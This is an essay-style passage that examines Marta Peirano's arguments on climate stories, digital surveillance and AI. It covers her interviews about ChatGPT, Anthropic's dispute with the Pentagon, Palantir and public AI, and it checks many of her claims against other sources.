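The publisher's Spanish summary of *Contra el futuro* describes the oldest story in the world, in which disaster strikes and a technology saves us. Peirano discussed several modern versions of this story in an interview with Pallarés (2022) for La Marea's climate magazine.

The grandest is the escape into space. Elon Musk talks of settling Mars and Jeff Bezos of colonies in orbit. Peirano thinks the two are competing to get rid of humanity and are selling a gated community for the rich and their servants, out of reach of the poor and of any revolution. This is more satire than prediction, since nobody is close to building such a place. Her practical objection is better. She argues that talk of leaving an overcrowded planet distracts from how unequally people use it.

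Peirano is more careful about carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from factory smoke or from the air. She said that people desperately need it to work, but that it is no solution if they take it as permission to go on consuming as before. She also opposes planting non-native trees, because they use up local water and often die.

She most directly attacks the story that consumers are to blame. She calls the carbon footprint a marketing campaign by the oil company BP, meant to make people too ashamed of their own cars and flights to criticise the company. BP did popularise the term with a large campaign in the 2000s, but the idea grew out of academic work on "ecological footprints" in the 1990s.

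One of her examples needs correcting. Pallarés asked about hysterectomies on migrant women in US detention as a form of population control, and Peirano answered that these had been going on since 2018. Later in 2022, a US Senate inquiry into a detention centre in Georgia found that a doctor had apparently performed excessive and often unnecessary gynaecological procedures on detainees, but it did not substantiate the allegation of mass hysterectomies.

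#### What citizens are to do

Peirano's own proposals are local and cheap. She wants smart water meters in every home, so that residents can see what they use and work together to find leaks in their building. Her model is Cape Town, which came close to shutting off its taps in 2018. She says the city avoided this because the public learned to manage water collectively. Residents did cut their consumption sharply, but the city's strict limits, higher prices and lower pipe pressure also helped, as did the rain that followed.

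She also recommends that people stop eating meat, which she calls free and "absolutely monumental" in its effect. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek estimated in 2018 that a world without animal products would need 76% less land for food and would cut food's greenhouse gas emissions by about half. Some of the freed land could grow forests that absorb carbon, as Peirano suggests. The world would still need to stop using coal, oil and gas, which cause most of the warming, and the change would not be free for people who raise animals for a living.

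Giving up bacon is a consumer's choice, which is in tension with her attack on BP. Her answer is to organise people into a "civil army" against climate change, trained in discipline and comradeship. She borrows from the philosopher William James, who in 1910 proposed a peaceful substitute for military service. She told Pallarés that technology can help but that "our neighbours" are the ones who save us. In the interview, she does not say who would command this army or how it would make a company or a government do something expensive.

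### Reception

Reviewers liked *El enemigo conoce el sistema*, mostly for its clarity. La Marea (2023) called it one of the clearest and most instructive works on its subject. Martínez Rosella called it essential for anyone working in communication, but her review is not a reliable check on its facts, because it opens with the claim that people have no neural activity between unlocking a phone and locking it again. Petronio, who read the book for possible publication in Brazil, thought it excellent and well documented. He disagrees with online reviews that accuse the book itself of manipulation, because he thinks any critical book will emphasise the bad side of its subject. This is a fair defence of the book's emphasis, but not of any wrong numbers in it.

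Kalandraka published Antía Veres's Galician translation, *O inimigo coñece o sistema*, and Elisabete Ramos's Portuguese translation, *O inimigo conhece o sistema*. There are no reliable sales figures for either the 2019 or the 2022 book.

### Rendueles on digital catastrophism

César Rendueles, a Spanish sociologist, has criticised a way of thinking close to that of Peirano's 2019 book. In an interview about his book *Redes vacías* (2026), which Desde Abajo published, he argues that people have swung from believing that the internet would free them to believing that it is destroying democracy. He thinks both beliefs attribute too much power to machines and overlook the underlying social processes. In an earlier essay with Araya Peralta, *Algoritmos iliberales*, he wrote that digital catastrophism was probably as unrealistic as the optimism before it. He does not name Peirano in the interview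 or the essay.

The objection applies to some of her work. She sometimes writes as if an algorithm could persuade a voter to change sides, which is more than the experiments show. A reader could also conclude that Trump won because of software and overlook the reasons so many people wanted to vote for him.

But Peirano doesn't think machines act by themselves. She has said that addiction serves a business and that the climate crisis is not a technical problem, and Rendueles could agree with both claims. Their remedies are also similar. He wants to take simple services such as messaging out of the market and give them to public institutions, which need not belong to the state, and she wanted rural cooperatives to lay their own fibre.

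They differ more over what to do with the data. Rendueles imagines prosecutors using artificial intelligence to catch tax evaders, and a ministry combining its records to send money to people in need without making them fill in a form. Peirano's 2015 warning about the next government applies to such a system too, since a different minister could search the same files for people to deport.

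## Columns, radio and interviews on artificial intelligence

By 2022 Peirano was writing for El País and had a section on technology and politics in *Las mañanas de RNE*, Spanish National Radio's morning programme, according to the biographical note in her policy paper *Hacia una nueva ilustración digital europea*. The CCCB still listed both jobs on 1 March 2024 and described the radio section as weekly.

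Peirano discussed her views on AI in some detail in two interviews. She spoke to the Peruvian newspaper La República in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, and to El hilo in March 2026, a month after the US government fell out with the AI company Anthropic.

### ChatGPT and the end of the social networks

ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text. In the La República interview (Ramos, 2023), Peirano called ChatGPT a more specialised form of platform capitalism, in which a company offers people something free or cheap that they couldn't do before, keeps their data and sells it however it likes. She said the older platforms had people's communications, but ChatGPT gets their most intimate thoughts. She added that users no longer need a million followers, because they have a voice that listens to them and knows who they are.

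She was right that people share intimate thoughts with chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is more than a million people a week out of about 800 million. But an OpenAI study from September classed only 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, while most asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing.

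The commercial part of the prediction has partly come true. In February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to American users of the free version and the cheapest subscription, chosen partly by the subject of the conversation. It says advertisers cannot see conversations or pay to change answers, and that it keeps advertisements away from subjects such as mental health. If OpenAI keeps these promises, its business is more restrained than the one Peirano described, though it resembles early Google as her 2019 book describes it.

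She also predicted that the time of Facebook, Instagram and Twitter was ending. She pointed out that the US Justice Department was taking Google to court over its treatment of competitors and that 41 states were suing Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for harming children's mental health.

The cases have hurt the companies less than she expected. In August 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in search, but a year later he refused to make Google sell its browser, Chrome. Meta won a separate monopoly case in November 2025. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety, a small sum for a company of its size. The number of people who use at least one Meta app each day grew from 3.1 billion in late 2023 to nearly 3.6 billion in late 2025.

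Peirano also said that people would lose the large groups in which they had organised social movements. The evidence for this is stronger. The social media companies are thriving, but their products are becoming less like social networks. The judge in Meta's monopoly trial found that Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, looking at posts from friends. They spent most of the rest watching videos from strangers.

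Peirano was wrong to say in the interview that 99% of AI-generated content was pornography made without consent. A 2023 survey by the firm Home Security Heroes found that 98% of deepfake videos were pornography, and these videos, which imitate real people, are only a small part of what AI produces. She did cite a real case, in which boys in Spain had made fake nude pictures of dozens of classmates, some of them 11 years old. She hoped that punishing them would teach the next generation, and in 2024 a court gave 15 minors a year's probation. But in January 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot on X, were making sexualised pictures of real women and children in huge numbers.

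### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On 26 February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its language model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Pastor reports in *Tech-obsessed and deranged* that President Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke", ordered an end to its defence contracts and put it on a list of threats to national security.

Peirano told El hilo that the government had first threatened either to use a Cold War law to force Anthropic to work for it or to declare the company a supply chain risk, a label normally kept for firms with links to hostile states. She called this extortion because the threats contradicted each other. Claude could hardly be both so necessary that the government had to seize it and too dangerous for any agency to use.

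Her history of the companies is less reliable. She said that engineers joined Google after the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then left to set up OpenAI. But Google's researchers presented the transformer in 2017, and Johnson (2022), in *A.I. Is Mastering Language. Should We Trust What It Says?*, dates OpenAI to 2015, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman among its founders. She is right that they worried about Google, though their emails from the time are more about one company controlling a very powerful AI than about Google's ties to the military. She also said that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, left OpenAI "very quickly", but he stayed for more than four years.

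She also said that the Biden administration invited AI companies to compete for a Pentagon contract in 2025 and that Anthropic won it. Biden left office that January, and in the summer the Pentagon, under Trump, gave contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI. Several companies already had military partners. Gonzalo Raffo Infonews (2025) lists OpenAI's work with the weapons maker Anduril and Google's with Lockheed Martin. Peirano may have been thinking of a November 2024 agreement, made while Biden was still president, that brought Anthropic's Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. For a time, Claude was the only leading model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

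Her portrait of Anthropic is generous. Amodei said current models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but he did not reject such weapons on principle, and he supported most other military uses. Peirano contrasted Anthropic with competitors that gave in, and when the host mentioned that OpenAI had rushed to the Pentagon, she said this surprised nobody. OpenAI did sign within hours of Trump's order, but it said its contract contained similar limits. It tightened the wording on surveillance a few days later, after heavy criticism.

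On 26 March, the day before the episode came out, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the supply-chain label. The judge thought both were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second label, which the Pentagon had issued under a different law. Anthropic could therefore keep working with other agencies while the lawsuits continued, but not on Pentagon contracts.

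### Making stored data usable

Peirano's most important point about AI is that it lets governments act immediately on surveillance data they used to just accumulate. Once Palantir had made their scattered records searchable, agencies had far more material than analysts could read. A language model can process it as it arrives, so an agency can follow number plates, phones and payments across a few streets without waiting a month for people to interpret the data.

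This is a good account of what language models add. Older software could match a number plate to a list, but it could not read thousands of reports in several languages and summarise them. But she exaggerates when she says nothing of the kind existed five years ago. The Pentagon's Project Maven was using AI to pick out objects in drone footage by 2018, when Google staff protested against the company's part in it.

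Human review becomes the weak point when a machine proposes targets faster. Peirano called Gaza a laboratory for new military technology. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers told him they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said analysts examined every target independently.

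#### What Claude did, and what it may not have done

The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the Pentagon had used Claude in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Peirano supported this report by arguing that officials had described analysing data in real time, that only an AI model could do that, and that Claude was the only one they had. But Project Maven shows that the military had other kinds of AI. She also took the speed of the raid as a sign of AI, although General Dan Caine, the head of the US armed forces, described months of work beforehand to learn where Maduro lived, travelled and ate. At one point she said that how exactly Claude was used can only be inferred.

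She was much more certain about immigration. She said that Palantir equipped with Claude was being used "to hunt people" in the United States. She named a Palantir program, ELITE, that shows agents where many deportable people are likely to live, and said that agents then identify those they catch by holding a phone up to their faces. The programs exist, and in January 2026 the news site 404 Media described ELITE as a map of possible targets, with a file on each person and a score for how likely their address is to be correct.

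Peirano concluded that the government was already using Claude to watch and pursue American citizens, whom she compared to dolphins caught in fishing nets. Claude's part in this is unproven. The 2024 agreement with Palantir covered defence and intelligence agencies, while ICE enforces immigration law, and 404 Media's report does not show that ELITE runs on Claude. Her point about citizens is sound even without Claude, since ProPublica counted more than 170 citizens whom immigration agents had held by October 2025.

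### The boomerang effect

Peirano told El hilo that any technology used to violate rights abroad is eventually used to violate them at home. She called this the boomerang effect and traced it to colonialism. A government first uses a tool on people in Vietnam or the East Indies, then on unpopular minorities in its own country, and finally on anyone. She argued that the crime defines the perpetrator and not the victim, so a state that has become used to such methods will find new people to use them on.

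The idea is older than computers. The Martinican poet Aimé Césaire argued in 1950 that Nazism had applied to Europeans what Europe had long done to its colonies. Closer to Peirano's subject, the historian Alfred McCoy has described how the US Army built files and networks of informers to control the Philippines after 1898, and how veterans of that work helped set up the surveillance of Americans during the First World War. Palantir, too, sold its software for fighting terrorism before immigration agents used it.

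But Peirano was wrong to say that this has "always" happened. The United States has killed people abroad with armed drones since the early 2000s without arming its police at home with them. Courts, voters and the risk of scandal can stop a tool from coming back, which is a reason to defend them.

She supported the argument with ICE's budget, asking what the new detention centres would be for once Trump had deported the 14 million people he has promised to deport. Congress gave ICE about $75 billion in July 2025, including $45 billion for detention. The need for detention is less temporary than she assumes, since people will go on crossing the border and overstaying visas. Still, her 2015 warning about the next government applies to the detention centres as well as to the data.

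The boomerang also shows a gap in Anthropic's conditions. The ban on mass surveillance protects only Americans, much like President Obama's assurances after the Snowden disclosures. El hilo's host, Eliezer Budasoff, said that Latin Americans had more reason to be afraid. If Peirano is right, a limit that allows a company's model to be used for mass surveillance of foreigners will not protect Americans for long.

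### Can a model be neutral?

Budasoff asked whether a neutral AI was possible. Peirano said that Google had spent 20 years training people to think so. She said they believe its first results are the best answers, when everything on the first page is paid for. The last claim is false, because Google charges only for the results it marks as sponsored, although these may fill the screen on a search for a hotel or a loan. She was closer to the truth about Amazon, which the US Federal Trade Commission accused in 2023 of crowding out relevant products with paid ones.

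She added that language models learn from what people have written, and because people are racist and sexist, the models repeat human errors on a large scale. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues tested several models for racial prejudice by giving them the same content in standard American English and in African American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in invented murder trials, sentenced them to death more often. The usual training had taught these models to avoid openly racist statements, which hid the prejudice without removing it.

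Peirano then said that such a system would never bring us closer to the truth. That does not follow, because developers also train models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Language models have since proved theorems that no human had proved, though a model that is excellent at mathematics can still judge people by how they speak.

### Who is responsible

Peirano argues that a company shares responsibility if a government uses its language model to spy on citizens or kill people. She reasons that a government can buy a helicopter or a tank and use it as it pleases, but a language model is a service that runs on the company's computers. The government can't use it for these purposes without the company's knowing participation, so the company cannot say that it only sold the technology.

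This applies well to a model that the company can watch and switch off, but less well on a classified network, where Anthropic told the court that it could not shut Claude down or change it during an operation. Some models can also run without the company's involvement. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download and run them, and it has changed its rules to allow the US military to do so. Meta is still responsible for that decision, but it cannot stop a particular use.

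Asked whether the law could still set limits or whether everything depended on people like Amodei, Peirano hoped for a consensus between governments and companies. She saw an "improbable" chance that the companies would agree among themselves not to help the US government act against its own citizens or those of other countries. A competitor can take any contract that one company refuses, as OpenAI's quick agreement with the Pentagon shows, and only a law would bind them all.

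### Building AI in public

Peirano tells people who call her a Luddite that she follows AI with "enormous excitement". She objects to its owners, and said one of her favourite lines is that AI models are too important to leave to the "magnificent seven", the nickname for the biggest American technology companies. She thinks AI research, which began in universities, should continue there. She wants Europe and other regions to build AI the way people built the internet, as a collective, decentralised project meant to benefit as many people as possible.

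This continues an older argument about technological sovereignty, a society's ability to run and control the digital systems it depends on. In the policy paper, written after the EU passed two major laws on digital platforms in July 2022, Peirano argued that Europe cannot regulate infrastructure that it does not own and that inspectors cannot examine because of intellectual property law. She thought Europe's target of making 20% of the world's chips by 2030 was almost impossible to reach. The European Court of Auditors agreed in 2025, when the Commission's forecast was 11.7%. Peirano was too pessimistic about regulation. One of the laws was meant to let WhatsApp users exchange messages with people on other apps, and Meta began to allow this in Europe in November 2025.

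#### The internet as a model

In the paper, Peirano says the telephone company AT&T turned down the US military's experimental network in the 1970s because it could not control the traffic. It became a public network linking universities until the government privatised it in 1995. She credits academics, not soldiers, with its design, which is only partly right because the Defense Department paid for much of their work. Her better point is that a public body can fund a technology for decades without knowing how anyone will make money from it.

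AI differs from the internet in two ways that matter here, and the first is technical. The internet breaks messages into packets that can take different routes, so it works without a centre and survives the loss of many of its machines. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, which is much easier when they are in the same building. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model on computers across three continents, but the model was small.

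Cost is the larger difference. The US National Science Foundation paid about $58 million for the internet's main public backbone between 1987 and 1995. Amazon alone planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and chips. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres, or "gigafactories". The fund would pay for serious research, but it is little more than a tenth of what Amazon planned to spend in a year. The centres will also depend on American chips. Dans (2026), in *Europa quiere soberania tecnologica… pero sigue alquilando su futuro*, argues that European sovereignty is more aspiration than reality, because even "European" services often run on foreign infrastructure.

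Peirano shared a stage in Barcelona in February 2023 with Francesca Bria, an Italian economist who had run the city's digital policy. In an interview in Minerva's *La más artificial de las inteligencias* (2023), Bria proposed a €100 billion European fund, financed initially by fines on technology companies, that would take shares in firms that profit from public research. *Hacia una gobernanza global de la inteligencia artificial de propósito general* (Bedia and Arnal, 2026) recommends public computing power and open models as a European "third way".

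Public AI need not match the most expensive models to be useful. Dans (2026), in *El imperio de las cajas negras descubre el miedo al código abierto*, argues that American companies presented ever larger models and data centres as inevitable, and that China is now competing with a different approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending only $5.6 million on the final training run of a strong model in 2024, excluding earlier experiments and the price of the chips. In 2025 two Swiss universities and a public supercomputing centre released Apertus, whose code, weights and training methods anyone may study and reuse. It is weaker than the best commercial models, but a school or a town hall can run it without sending data to a company. Peirano's plan looks realistic for that kind of use but very expensive for frontier models.

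Public AI also conflicts with her argument about responsibility. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it owned Claude. If a government owned the model, or if anyone could download it, no company could refuse. Public AI would therefore need independent courts and strict limits on how the police and the army use it. Peirano told El hilo that the technical solutions already exist and that what is missing is a generation of politicians who are up to the job.

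### One machine or many

In *Poder y política de la Inteligencia Artificial*, the introduction to a special issue of the Spanish journal Teknokultura, Cabrera Altieri, Rovira Sancho and Carrasco-Campos (2025) make a related argument. They object to treating AI as a "megamachine" with a fixed destiny. The singular name, they write, hides many different programs, some of which people have used for years, and lets "AI" become the hero or villain of a story. They argue that it also suits AI companies, whose shares rise if progress looks unstoppable and resistance useless. They compare AI to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess automaton with a human player hidden inside, and identify capital as AI's hidden player.

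Peirano agrees with most of this. She told El hilo that people who say technology frightens them usually mean AI models, and that technology is much broader. Like Cabrera Altieri and colleagues, she thinks the problem is who controls AI and for what purpose. But her talk of "total surveillance" and of tentacles reaching into cities sounds a lot like a description of a megamachine. This habit partly explains the mistakes in her account of Palantir, where she joins a military contract, an immigration program and a language model into one system before showing that they are connected.

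The Teknokultura introduction treats superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as something out of films. That view was already hard to defend in March 2025, when leading companies were openly trying to build superintelligence. Peirano does not discuss superintelligence, human extinction or AI escaping human control in either interview, although the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement in May 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. She did not raise these risks even when Budasoff suggested that alarming news about AI helps the billionaires in charge, because a sense of urgency gives them a blank cheque. Public ownership would not remove these risks, since a university could also lose control of a powerful system, but it might ease the commercial race that pushes companies to build one quickly.
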